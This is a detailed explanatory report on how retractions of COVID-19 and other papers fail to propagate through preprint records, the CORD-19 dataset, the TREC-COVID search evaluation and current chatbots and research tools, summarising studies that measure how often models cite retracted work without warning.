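When a journal retracts an article properly, software can find a separate notice, a Crossref entry pointing to the affected DOI and a label in PubMed. Preprints have no equally uniform system. Programs can download records from three large servers, arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv. *Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints* (Collins and Alexander, 2022) lists what those records generally contain, including the title, abstract, authors, date, DOI, version number and the DOI of any journal article, but the list has no field for withdrawal.

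Even the link to the journal article is often missing. Collins and Alexander counted 13,194 COVID-19 preprints on medRxiv up to June 2021, and 32% had a link. Many of the rest had not yet reached a journal, but Collins and Alexander warn that the records also omit some published papers.

A program therefore has to find the withdrawal in the text, and servers record it differently. On medRxiv, a withdrawal statement becomes the newest version of the paper. Another website's copy of the Crossref record for Elgazzar's preprint, *Efficacy and Safety of Ivermectin for Treatment and prophylaxis of COVID-19 Pandemic*, has "WITHDRAWN:" before the title but still shows the original abstract. The Surgisphere preprint disappeared from SSRN.

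Research Square gives each version of a preprint its own DOI, ending in v1, v2 and so on, and Elgazzar's preprint had reached v3 when Brown examined it. A tool that had stored v1 in November 2020 would need to apply a withdrawal recorded under another version's DOI to its own copy.

George Washington University's *Searching for Retractions* describes a search that picks up notices in a medical database by their standard wording, such as "Retraction in" or "Expression of concern for". The medical librarians found withdrawn preprints harder to capture, and some articles they had been tracking disappeared.

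Hill's review shows that a retraction label can also mislead. PubMed's record of the journal article, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021), is marked "Retracted Publication", but its abstract contains the revised ratio of 0.90. The text under the article's DOI must be later than the version the journal accepted on 5 July, because it discusses the withdrawal of Elgazzar's preprint on 14 July. A tool that deleted retracted papers would delete this estimate and could keep the January preprint with its ratio of 0.25. Research Square left that preprint online with an editorial note on its first page, but the abstract, the part a search tool is most likely to store, is unchanged.

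### Journals and preprints compared

Bad COVID-19 research appeared in peer-reviewed journals as well as in preprints like the Egyptian trial. The Lebanese trial had passed peer review, and the journal Viruses published the retraction notice by Samaha, Mouawia and colleagues in October 2021. The two Surgisphere papers on COVID-19 that drew the most attention had also appeared in leading journals.

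A team led by Jitendra Kumar Meena at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi used the Retraction Watch database to count retractions of COVID-19 papers published between January 2020 and 10 March 2022. Science Chronicle's *COVID-19 saw more retractions in science journals than preprints* reports that they found 143 retracted journal papers and 40 retracted preprints. The median time to retraction was 139 days for journal papers and 29 for preprints. Preprints were most often retracted because of concerns about their data or results, and journal papers mainly because of fake peer review and duplicate publication.

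These are totals, not rates. About 24% of the COVID-19 papers that Fraser and colleagues counted in the first ten months of 2020 were preprints, and preprints make up 22% of the retractions in the Delhi count. The two counts cover different periods, but the comparison doesn't suggest that preprints were much more or less likely to be retracted than other papers. A low number of retracted preprints also doesn't prove that preprints are of good quality, because authors can abandon a flawed preprint without withdrawing it.

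The median time to withdrawal is also less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only papers retracted by March 2022. It leaves out slow cases such as the Marseille hydroxychloroquine paper, which its journal retracted in December 2024. Elgazzar's preprint stayed up for about eight months, many times longer than the median for preprints. The Delhi study was a preprint when Science Chronicle first published its article in 2022.

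### Recording what each conclusion rests on

To handle a case like the Elgazzar trial, a system has to store which conclusions rest on which studies. Reference lists don't show this. Hill and colleagues still cite the trial in their revised review to explain why they excluded it, so a program that flagged every paper citing the trial would flag their review too.

The record also has to cover each conclusion separately, because a review usually contains several. In the January 2021 preprint, Elgazzar's data contributed to the estimate for deaths and to the findings on three blood markers of inflammation, so these needed recalculating after the withdrawal. The finding that higher doses cleared the virus faster came from other trials and could still be judged on their evidence.

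An ivermectin review's title doesn't show whether it counted Elgazzar's patients, so a list of its included trials is needed. i-Base, a British charity that publishes information on HIV treatment, described two meta-analyses from 2021 that disagreed about the drug. One pooled ten trials with 1,173 patients, found a risk ratio for death of 0.37, with an interval of 0.12 to 1.13, and concluded that ivermectin was not a viable treatment. The other included more trials and was more favourable. Researchers have continued to pool the trials, most recently in *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). A search for ivermectin and "meta-analysis" will return all of these reviews.

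To recalculate a pooled estimate without a withdrawn trial, a system would need the identity of every trial, the number of patients and deaths in each group, and the pooling method. Reviews often print these numbers in a forest plot, a chart with one line per trial, and converting a PDF to text can scramble its columns. People would still have to judge the remaining trials. In Hill's review, recalculation would have moved the ratio only to about 0.62, and a person still had to decide that the Iranian trial was too weak to include.

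Authors sometimes trace their reliance on a retracted study by hand. In 2022 a group at the University of Sharjah published a review of ivermectin that described a Brazilian trial of 32 patients, which was later retracted. In *Correction*, Awad, Hassan and colleagues (2024) told readers to ignore the paragraph about the trial and quoted that paragraph in full. The correction is precise enough for software to use, but it has its own DOI, so a retrieval system that had already indexed the review would keep supplying the paragraph until its operator collected the correction and matched it to the review.

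## CORD-19 and the search engines built on it in 2020

Most teams that built a COVID-19 search engine in 2020 downloaded their papers from CORD-19, the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset, instead of collecting them themselves. The dataset was free and in a form that software can read. The Allen Institute for AI assembled it at the White House's request, with partners including Microsoft and the US National Library of Medicine. The first release, on 16 March 2020, held more than 29,000 articles, over 13,000 of them with full text, according to *Call to Action to the Tech Community*, the launch statement from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that took part. Dozens of tools relied on CORD-19, so anything it left out about a paper's status was missing from all of them unless their developers added it.

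### How the institute assembled the dataset

*CORD-19* (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the institute took papers from PubMed, PubMed Central, the WHO's COVID-19 database and three preprint servers (bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv). Publishers such as Elsevier supplied more full texts. Software kept every paper that contained one of nine terms, such as "COVID-19", "Coronavirus" or "MERS-CoV", in its title, abstract or body. This brought in a lot of older work on related viruses, and in June 2020 only about 40% of the papers in the collection were from that year.

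The same paper often arrived from several sources. The software merged two records if they shared one identifier, such as a DOI or PubMed number, and no others conflicted. Each merged paper received a new identifier, the CORD_UID, which was meant to stay the same across releases. Lo and colleagues chose a cautious merging rule because they thought a few leftover duplicates would do less harm than losing a unique paper. As a result, a preprint and its journal version usually remained separate entries.

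When the software merged records, it chose one as the main entry, preferring those that came with document files and had the most permissive copyright licence. Lo and colleagues do not list date or peer review among the criteria, so an older free copy could take precedence over a newer restricted one.

The institute released a new version about once a week at first and daily from 26 May 2020. By mid-June people had downloaded the dataset more than 200,000 times.

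### No column for retractions

The documentation from the Allen Institute for AI (2020) lists 19 columns in the main table of papers, including title, abstract, authors, journal, date, licence and several identifiers. No column records whether a paper has passed peer review, which version of a preprint it is, or whether a journal has retracted it. A developer could usually recognise a preprint from the source and licence columns. Neither the documentation nor the paper by Lo and colleagues mentions retraction.

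CORD-19 also had no column for publication types. PubMed's plain-text record of the NEJM's Surgisphere paper shows the retraction only in that field, so copying every other part of the record would still have lost the warning. If a publisher had put "RETRACTED:" in front of a title, the warning could have come through in the title column. Developers could also have checked DOIs against a list of retractions, but the most complete list was not yet free.

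The institute warned in CORD-19's documentation that it did not intend to clean the data enough for people to read papers directly from it. That was reasonable for text-mining research, but the search engines built on CORD-19 showed its contents to doctors and scientists.

The best record of how entries changed comes from the organisers of TREC-COVID, an evaluation of search engines on CORD-19, because they had to keep track of each paper. *TREC-COVID* (Voorhees, Alam and colleagues, 2020) compares the releases of 10 April and 1 May. Of about 51,000 papers, 1,041 had a different title, abstract or full text. Most changes were small edits, but 284 papers had gained an abstract or full text.

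Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021) report in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* that about 7,000 papers disappeared between the releases of 1 May and 19 May, a much larger change than the previous one. About 2,000 of them had only received a new identifier. Papers could also drop out because a source had withdrawn them, a preprint had been published in a journal, or they no longer met the institute's criteria. A tool that replaced its whole copy with each release would therefore lose some withdrawn papers, a crude kind of correction, but its developer could not tell from the table of papers why any of them had gone.

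### How TREC-COVID tested search engines

TREC-COVID was run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency unrelated to NISO, together with the Allen Institute and three medical partners. It had five rounds between April and August 2020, and each round used one fixed release of CORD-19. Roberts and colleagues give these figures:

| Round | CORD-19 release | Papers | Topics | Teams | Judgments so far |
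|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 April | 51,103 | 30 | 56 | 8,691 |
| 2 | 1 May | 59,851 | 35 | 51 | 20,728 |
| 3 | 19 May | 128,492 | 40 | 31 | 33,068 |
| 4 | 19 June | 157,817 | 45 | 27 | 46,203 |
| 5 | 16 July | 191,175 | 50 | 28 | 69,318 |

Each topic had a few keywords, a question and a longer description. For one topic in the last round, the keywords were "dexamethasone coronavirus" and the question was what evidence there was for the drug as a treatment. The organisers added five topics per round to keep up with the news. Teams had 8 to 12 days to return a list of up to 1,000 papers for each topic, with those most likely to be relevant at the top. In all, 92 teams submitted 556 complete sets of these lists, called runs.

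The organisers pooled the papers near the top of the submitted runs and had people judge only those, because nobody could check every paper against every topic. In Round 1 they took the top seven papers per topic from one run per team. Together with some earlier judging, this covered 0.57% of the possible pairs of topic and paper, according to *CO-Search* (2020), which describes one of the competing systems. Most scoring measures treated unjudged papers as irrelevant.

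The judges were professional indexers from the National Library of Medicine, medical students, and other people with medical or biomedical degrees. They marked a paper relevant if it answered the topic's question on its own, partially relevant if it answered part of it, and otherwise not relevant. The organisers assumed that a judge could get through 50 papers an hour, or one every 72 seconds, and did not require anyone to read a whole paper. A judge could see what a paper was about in that time, but could not be expected to find errors like the copied patients in the Egyptian ivermectin trial, which took a password-protected data file and a specialist in numerical errors to uncover.

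Each judgment applied to a particular release of CORD-19. If a paper's text changed, judges looked at it again, and if a paper dropped out of the dataset, the organisers removed its judgments. Some judges told Voorhees and colleagues that they might have marked earlier papers differently given what they had since learned, but the organisers did not reopen judgments to reflect changes in the science.

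NIST published the judgments after every round, and teams could use them to train their systems for the next. To avoid scoring a system on judgments it could have trained on, the organisers removed every previously judged paper for a topic from the new runs and scored only the rest, a method called residual collection scoring. As a result, once judges had marked a paper for a topic, ranking it in later rounds could not change an engine's score, even if a journal had since retracted the paper. The exception was a paper whose text had changed, which went back to the judges.

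### Which systems did well

In Round 1 the best fully automatic run used neither machine learning nor medical knowledge. Feedback systems, which learned from earlier judgments, then did better, and by Round 5 the best automatic run came 33rd. Many of the strong systems gathered candidate papers by matching keywords, then re-ranked them with a neural language model. In the winning run of Round 5, an average of between 17 and 18 of the first 20 papers were at least partially relevant.

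Scores from different rounds are not comparable because both the papers and the topics changed. Individual rankings were also uncertain because so few papers had been judged. *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (2020), a report by a participating team, says that further judging moved one of the team's Round 1 runs up 35 places. But Roberts and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that many more judgments would hardly have changed the overall ranking.

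### A retracted paper can raise the score

One of the main measures in TREC-COVID was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). A relevant paper earns 2 points and a partially relevant one 1 point. Each paper's points are divided by a number that grows with its position in the list, so that papers near the top count for more:

DCG = sum over positions *i* of (points at position *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

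The total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. A simpler measure, precision at 5, is the share of the first five papers that are at least partially relevant.

Suppose a small collection contains only three papers on whether hydroxychloroquine saves hospital patients' lives. They are a retracted observational study, a sound randomised trial, and a laboratory study that answers part of the question. Engine A ignores retractions, and Engine B is identical except that it removes retracted papers.

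| Position | Divisor | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Retracted study, 2 points | Randomised trial, 2 points |
| 2 | 1.58 | Randomised trial, 2 points | Laboratory study, 1 point |
| 3 | 2.00 | Laboratory study, 1 point | Off-topic paper, 0 |
| 4 | 2.32 | Off-topic paper, 0 | Off-topic paper, 0 |
| 5 | 2.58 | Off-topic paper, 0 | Off-topic paper, 0 |
| DCG | | 3.76 | 2.63 |
| nDCG at 5 | | 1.00 | 0.70 |
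| Precision at 5 | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Engine A gets a perfect nDCG for putting the retracted study first, and Engine B loses almost a third of its score for leaving it out. If the judges gave the retracted study 0 points, the same formula would give Engine B 1.00 and Engine A 0.67. The result depends on whether the judges consider only what a paper is about (relevance) or also whether its findings are reliable (validity).

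TREC-COVID's judges marked papers for their relevance to a topic. One topic was hydroxychloroquine, and another was whether ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, put patients at greater risk. By the definitions of relevance, the Surgisphere paper in the Lancet was relevant to the first topic, and the one in the NEJM was at least partially relevant to the second. Teams submitted their Round 3 runs on 3 June, the day before both retractions. Under these definitions, the retractions would not have changed either paper's mark, although a judge who had followed the news might have marked it down anyway.

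There were good reasons to leave validity out. Judges could assess relevance quickly and fairly consistently, while validity can take months to settle and may change afterwards. Some users also need retracted papers, and giving those papers 0 points would penalise an engine for finding them. A separate, dated mark for validity would avoid this.

Roberts and colleagues, who organised the evaluation, write that search after a pandemic may require filtering out much of the early information because it has become outdated. The evaluation ended in August 2020, too early to test this.

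### The tools that people used

*Covidex* (2020) describes a public search engine for CORD-19 that found candidates by keyword and re-ranked them with T5, a language model from Google. The engine had the best feedback run in Round 3 of TREC-COVID. It searched both the preprints and the journal articles in CORD-19. It indexed paragraphs individually, which could separate them from a warning in the title.

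CO-Search was a step closer to today's chatbots. It found papers by combining keyword matching with embeddings, then used a question-answering model and a summary-writing model to help re-rank them. Counting only judged papers, it was the best automatic system in each of the first two rounds. Another tool, SciFact, searched for papers that supported or contradicted a claim about COVID-19. It compared the claim with what a paper reported, but didn't test whether the paper's findings were valid. The Surgisphere study reported more deaths among patients on hydroxychloroquine, so SciFact would have counted it as evidence against the claim that the drug saves lives.

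LitCovid, from the US National Library of Medicine, was more selective. It searched only PubMed, and people checked the results by hand before sorting them into eight categories such as treatment and prevention, as *COVID-19 Publications in Family Medicine Journals in 2020* explains. This kept out most preprints, since PubMed holds few of them, but it could not keep out the two Surgisphere papers, which were published in journals. Each entry linked to its PubMed record, where retractions were labelled.

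CoronaCentral merged PubMed and CORD-19. According to the description of its data file (*CoronaCentral*, 2022), a single field held the name of either the journal or the preprint server, so a program reading that field would need a list of preprint servers to tell the two apart.

### After the updates stopped

Pivetta (2024) reports in *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* that the Allen Institute last updated CORD-19 in June 2022, when it held over a million articles. The journal that published the Marseille hydroxychloroquine paper retracted it two and a half years later, so any copy in the final release has no warning of the retraction. The dataset remained available to download, and its entry in AWS's register of open data, *COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19)*, gives the update frequency as "Weekly". A developer who relied on that entry could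 believe the data were current.

People kept building tools from old releases. In January 2024, Pivetta posted a search tool that ran on 268,170 English abstracts from the release of 1 October 2020. That release came out before the RECOVERY trial's result on convalescent plasma. The tool can sort papers by date, but its newest paper on any treatment is from 2020.

NIST also kept the evaluation data available. The largest set, TREC-COVID Complete, combines all 69,318 judgments with the release of 16 July 2020. It is the easiest to use because it has no time dimension, and an engine scores well on it by finding what judges considered relevant that summer. Three other versions preserve the order of the rounds, so researchers can test how a system performs as papers and topics accumulate. Later developers have also used the judgments, including those who built the literature-sorting tool described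 in *COVoc and COVTriage*.

Medical RAG systems now follow much the same steps as the best systems of 2020 and, like CO-Search, end with a model that writes text. Judging has moved somewhat closer to validity, since the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues checked for the facts a good answer needed as well as the right topic. The older test data could be improved in a similar way. CORD-19 has a DOI for most papers, so a researcher could match those DOIs against Crossref's combined list, mark the papers that journals have since retracted, and rescore the archived runs.

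## Chatbots and research tools tested on retracted papers

The search engines of 2020 returned lists of papers, and a user who opened one could see a retraction notice on the journal's page. Chatbots and newer research tools write an answer, so the user may never open the paper. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether these systems use retracted papers and whether they warn the user when they do.

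### A chatbot asked to rate retracted papers

For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose papers whose problems a language model was most likely to have learned about. They combined the Retraction Watch database with the papers Scopus marks as retracted, ranked all 56,705 by online attention, and kept 217 of the most discussed. Journals had retracted most of these, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or serious public criticism.

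In September 2024 the team gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it 30 times per paper to rate the research on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess its universities. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. Most papers (73%) had an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). For five of the 27 lowest-rated papers, the reports called the topic (for instance, hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19) controversial but did not criticise the paper for it.

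The test was indirect because the prompt never asked about retraction. But the model could use information about a retraction when it had it. For two other papers, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the model gave them 1.01 and 1.13 stars.

The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model called the claim true in 44% of its answers, consistent with research in 10% and partly true in 13%. It called the claim false in 1%. A retraction does not prove a claim false, so some of the positive answers may have been correct. But the model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of that species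 is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

The model's answers were more cautious about COVID-19. It cast doubt on five of the 61 claims all ten times it was asked about them, and three of those five were about ivermectin, face masks or vaccination during the pandemic. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that it was either trained on a lot of text about these topics or had safeguards for them. Late retractions do not explain the other results, because only three of the 61 claims came from papers retracted after the model's training cutoff of 1 October 2023.

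### Questions written from the papers themselves

Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. In June 2025 the magazine put questions based on the same papers to four tools advertised for research. Consensus cited 18 of the 21, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none mentioned a retraction. The magazine did not name the models inside the tools.

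A low count is not necessarily a good result, as a larger test by Gu's group made clear. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, collected 93 retracted papers on stem cells and turned the conclusion of each into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" The retracted paper was therefore the right answer, and the test was whether the model would add a warning. The paper's text and table differ on a few counts. These are the table's:

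| Model | Used a retracted paper | Noted the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT gave a warning in 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in 46%. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper because it made up nearly all its references, so it would have ranked first in a test that counted only retracted citations.

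ChatGPT-4o did much better here than GPT-4o mini in the rating test. The questions asked it to name a study, so it was more likely to mention facts about that study, including its retraction. The papers were also unusually easy to recognise, because the team had found them by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction". Yao and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between the models came from their training data or from how they look things up.

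### Nine tools and five questions

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, published in May 2026 as *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers. The 15 were the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. Five of them dealt with COVID-19 or the pandemic, including the Marseille hydroxychloroquine paper.

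For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice. An overview or list counted as wrong if it included the retracted paper without a warning. Vague words such as "controversial" did not count as a warning.

| Tool and version | All five questions right (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overview or list, no warning (of 15) | Second answer marked differently (of 75) |
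|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS, July 2025 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus, July 2025 | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The three tools built for research did worst, and none of them answered all five questions correctly for any paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. With so few papers, the gaps between tools with similar scores could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT may also have had a small advantage, because the researchers used ChatGPT 4 to write the topic keywords for their prompts.

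The third column has the same weakness as the count of retracted citations in the stem-cell test. A tool that never found the paper scored as well as one that found it and filtered it out, so Copilot's two errors do not show that it filters out retractions.

Labenbacher and colleagues treated OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for health professionals, separately because it covers only health care and returned results for only some of the 15 papers. The tool did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles.

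Their account of earlier research needs a correction. They write that Gu's imaging study found ChatGPT using retracted papers without acknowledgement in more than 70% of prompts, but MIT Technology Review reported five cases in 21.

The newest chatbot these groups tested was ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Their results may not hold for chatbots released in 2026, and no group appears to have published a comparable test of one.

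### Asking a model directly whether a paper was retracted

A researcher might use a chatbot to check a reference list for retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of this by Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions on record, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

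On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The chatbots evidently associated the name with retraction but could not reliably identify which papers had been retracted. When the team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers were now hedged with phrases such as "worth double-checking".

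Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, put the same question to three models that ran offline and so could answer only from memory. The 161 papers he used, taken from the earlier set of 217, had all been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the earliest training cutoff. He gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked for a yes or no answer.

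GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, recognised 29 of the 161 well-known retracted papers as retracted (18%). Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). Each model described the rest as not retracted. All three missed the same 125 papers and recognised the same 14, far more overlap than chance would produce. Evidently, only a minority of the retractions had left a trace in all three models' training data. Even when a model was right, its explanation was usually partly wrong, often giving the wrong journal name or an invented reason.

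To test whether the models could spot bad papers by reading them, Thelwall also asked whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles it judged in every journal, and GPT OSS for 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. A tool that used these answers to flag unreliable papers would flag most of the literature.

### How often a warning from memory would be right

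A developer could let a model warn users about retractions from memory, without checking any records. The value of such a warning depends on the detection rate *d* (the share of retracted papers that the model flags), the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of sound papers that it flags) and the share *p* of all papers that are retracted:

share of warnings that are right = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

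Thelwall measured false alarms on 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. Given full texts, the models made 55 false claims of retraction: 40 from GPT OSS, 15 from Gemma 3 and none from DeepSeek R1. Given only titles and abstracts, the input used in the detection test, they made 28 false claims and gave 48,803 correct answers. The paper does not split the 28 by model, so only a pooled false-alarm rate can be calculated. Because more than one model answered for many articles, that rate is based on answers rather than articles, and it comes to 28 of 48,831, or 0.057%. It leaves out tens of thousands of cases in which a model gave no usable answer. The pooled detection rate is 73 of 483 answers, or 15.1%.

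The share of retracted papers has to be assumed. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that carry out research, implies that about 0.2% of the papers a tool would cite from a broad database are retracted. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted 1,657 retracted papers and 3,035,375 others published in 2024 in Scopus, a lower share of about 0.05%. Journals will probably retract more of the 2024 papers.

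The table shows what would happen if a model checked 100,000 papers. The 2% share represents a hypothetical topic with many retractions. The last row is based on Metze's chatbots. It assumes a detection rate of 50%, slightly better than they achieved, and uses the lower of their two false-alarm rates.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share retracted | Correct warnings | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
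|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1% | 0.057% | 0.05% | 8 | 57 | 12% |
| 15.1% | 0.057% | 0.2% | 30 | 57 | 35% |
| 15.1% | 0.057% | 2% | 302 | 56 | 84% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 100 | 4,491 | 2% |

In the second row, 30 of the 87 warnings are right, and the model misses 170 of the 200 retracted papers. A warning raises the chance that a paper is retracted from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 3, which is a good reason to look the paper up but not to discard it. Without a warning, the chance falls only from 0.20% to 0.17%, so the user learns almost nothing. Actual detection would probably be worse, since Thelwall chose widely discussed papers.

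The false-alarm rate matters most because sound papers far outnumber retracted ones. Yao and colleagues found no false alarms among 20 sound papers, but 20 is far too few to distinguish a rate of 0.057% from one of 4.5%. Looking up a paper's DOI in the free list of retractions avoids most false alarms.

### Why the warnings go missing

Training text is one reason chatbots miss retractions. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, the scientific part of a public corpus for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three, and 48% of those in health and biology. For 79% of the retracted papers in a checked sample, nothing anywhere in the corpus mentioned the retraction. A model trained on this corpus alone could not learn about most of these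 retractions.

These figures are estimates. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and an AI model, Claude, did the checking with little human review. The first check of the matching method fell short of its target, so Gracia measured the error rate on 150 new cases and corrected the total for it. Large AI companies also use far more than one public corpus, so the study cannot show which papers were in the training data of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5.

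Models may also have a retraction in their training data but fail to connect it to the paper. When the three models Thelwall tested answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often gave the reason that its title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, as if the question were only about the text supplied. Three papers in his set of sound articles had in fact been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified these papers as retracted in eight of nine answers.

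Gracia found something similar with corrections to European Union law. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, saw the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side and had to choose the one in force. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, which is near chance. When both versions were dated and the corrected one was labelled as a correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and legal passages are not medical papers, but the larger models reliably used a text's status when it was given to them.

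Research tools should have an advantage here, because they search a collection that their operators can update. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several rely on static databases that their operators do not regularly synchronise with PubMed or with Crossmark, the publishers' service for checking a paper's status, but they could not confirm this from outside.

*Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, describes how librarians searched three tools for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. SciSpace displayed the original PDF without a watermark. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit had a newer,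 watermarked PDF, but its summary did not mention the retraction.

Elicit's summary shows that a warning can be in the collection and still not reach the user. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, investigated where such warnings get lost. He first asked eight tools about a retracted paper on scientific mentorship that had caused a public controversy. Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and the retraction. He then tried a paper that its authors had quietly retracted in 2021 after a reader found errors, and ScholarQA summarised it with no warning. Tay thinks the tool's information about the first retraction came from other articles that discussed it, and there were none for the second.

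Undermind, another research tool, missed the famous retraction but caught the less publicized one, because only the less publicized paper had "RETRACTED" in its title in Undermind's records. The deep research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web, flagged both papers, relying on a post on the Retraction Watch website for the less publicized one.

This supports the suspicion that the Surgisphere paper in the Lancet would be an easy test. Tay tried only two papers, so his tests suggest causes but cannot show how common each is.

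Tay also uploaded PDFs of a retracted paper to several systems. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised the paper with no warning, even when the PDF had a large "RETRACTED" stamp. It is not clear whether the stamp was lost when the PDF was converted to text or the models ignored it. He found that NotebookLM often missed the stamp unless he asked about retraction.

### A score for citing retracted papers

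Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure, and the usual ones give no credit for avoiding retracted work. TREC-COVID's scoring could even penalise it. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score, *R*ₐ, that anyone could calculate from the Crossref and Retraction Watch records:

*R*ₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

If an answer about ivermectin supports its claims with ten citations, and two of them are to retracted trials with no warning, it scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If it also mentions a third retracted trial only to explain why reviewers excluded it, that citation counts in neither number and the score stays at 0.8. The denominator counts only citations that support a claim, so that a system cannot raise its score by adding irrelevant references.

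Chauhan expects a system that cites widely from PubMed to score about 0.998 without trying to avoid retracted papers, because retractions are rare. An average over ordinary questions would therefore be of little use, and the score is more useful on disputed topics where retracted papers cluster.

The score gives a perfect 1 to an answer with no citations, because the top of the fraction is zero. GPT-4o mini could therefore have endorsed all 61 claims from retracted papers without citing anything and still scored 1. The score treats every citation alike, so one retracted trial among 20 citations lowers it by only 0.05, even if the whole conclusion depends on that trial. An answer that cited the January 2021 version of Hill's ivermectin review would lose nothing for the Egyptian trial that the review included. Chauhan has not yet tested any system with the score.

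### What vendors changed

Consensus made the clearest change, when it began combining retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. Its co-founder Christian Salem told MIT Technology Review that until recently the company "didn't have great retraction data". When the magazine repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited 5 of the 21 retracted papers, down from 18 in June. Labenbacher and colleagues tested the July version and still got unflagged retracted papers for 6 of their 15 topics. Their testing ran from June to September, so they may have tested the tool before the change had fully taken effect.

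Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, the free research index, and that it was still adding other sources. OpenAlex looks like a good source for older retractions. Gracia found that it had marked 392 of 397 papers retracted at least two years earlier. But OpenAlex also marks most retraction notices as retracted, so a filter that relies on it has to avoid removing the notices.

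According to Tay, the long-established databases Scopus and Web of Science exclude retracted papers from their AI assistants, Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, has also added Retraction Watch's reasons for each retraction to the database's ordinary search results.

Others had changed little by September 2025. The Allen Institute for AI said that ScholarQA did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity replied that it did not claim to be fully accurate. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Thelwall and colleagues searched OpenAI's help pages in June 2025 and found no mention of retractions. The site's support chatbot replied that ChatGPT would not flag or filter retracted research on its own.

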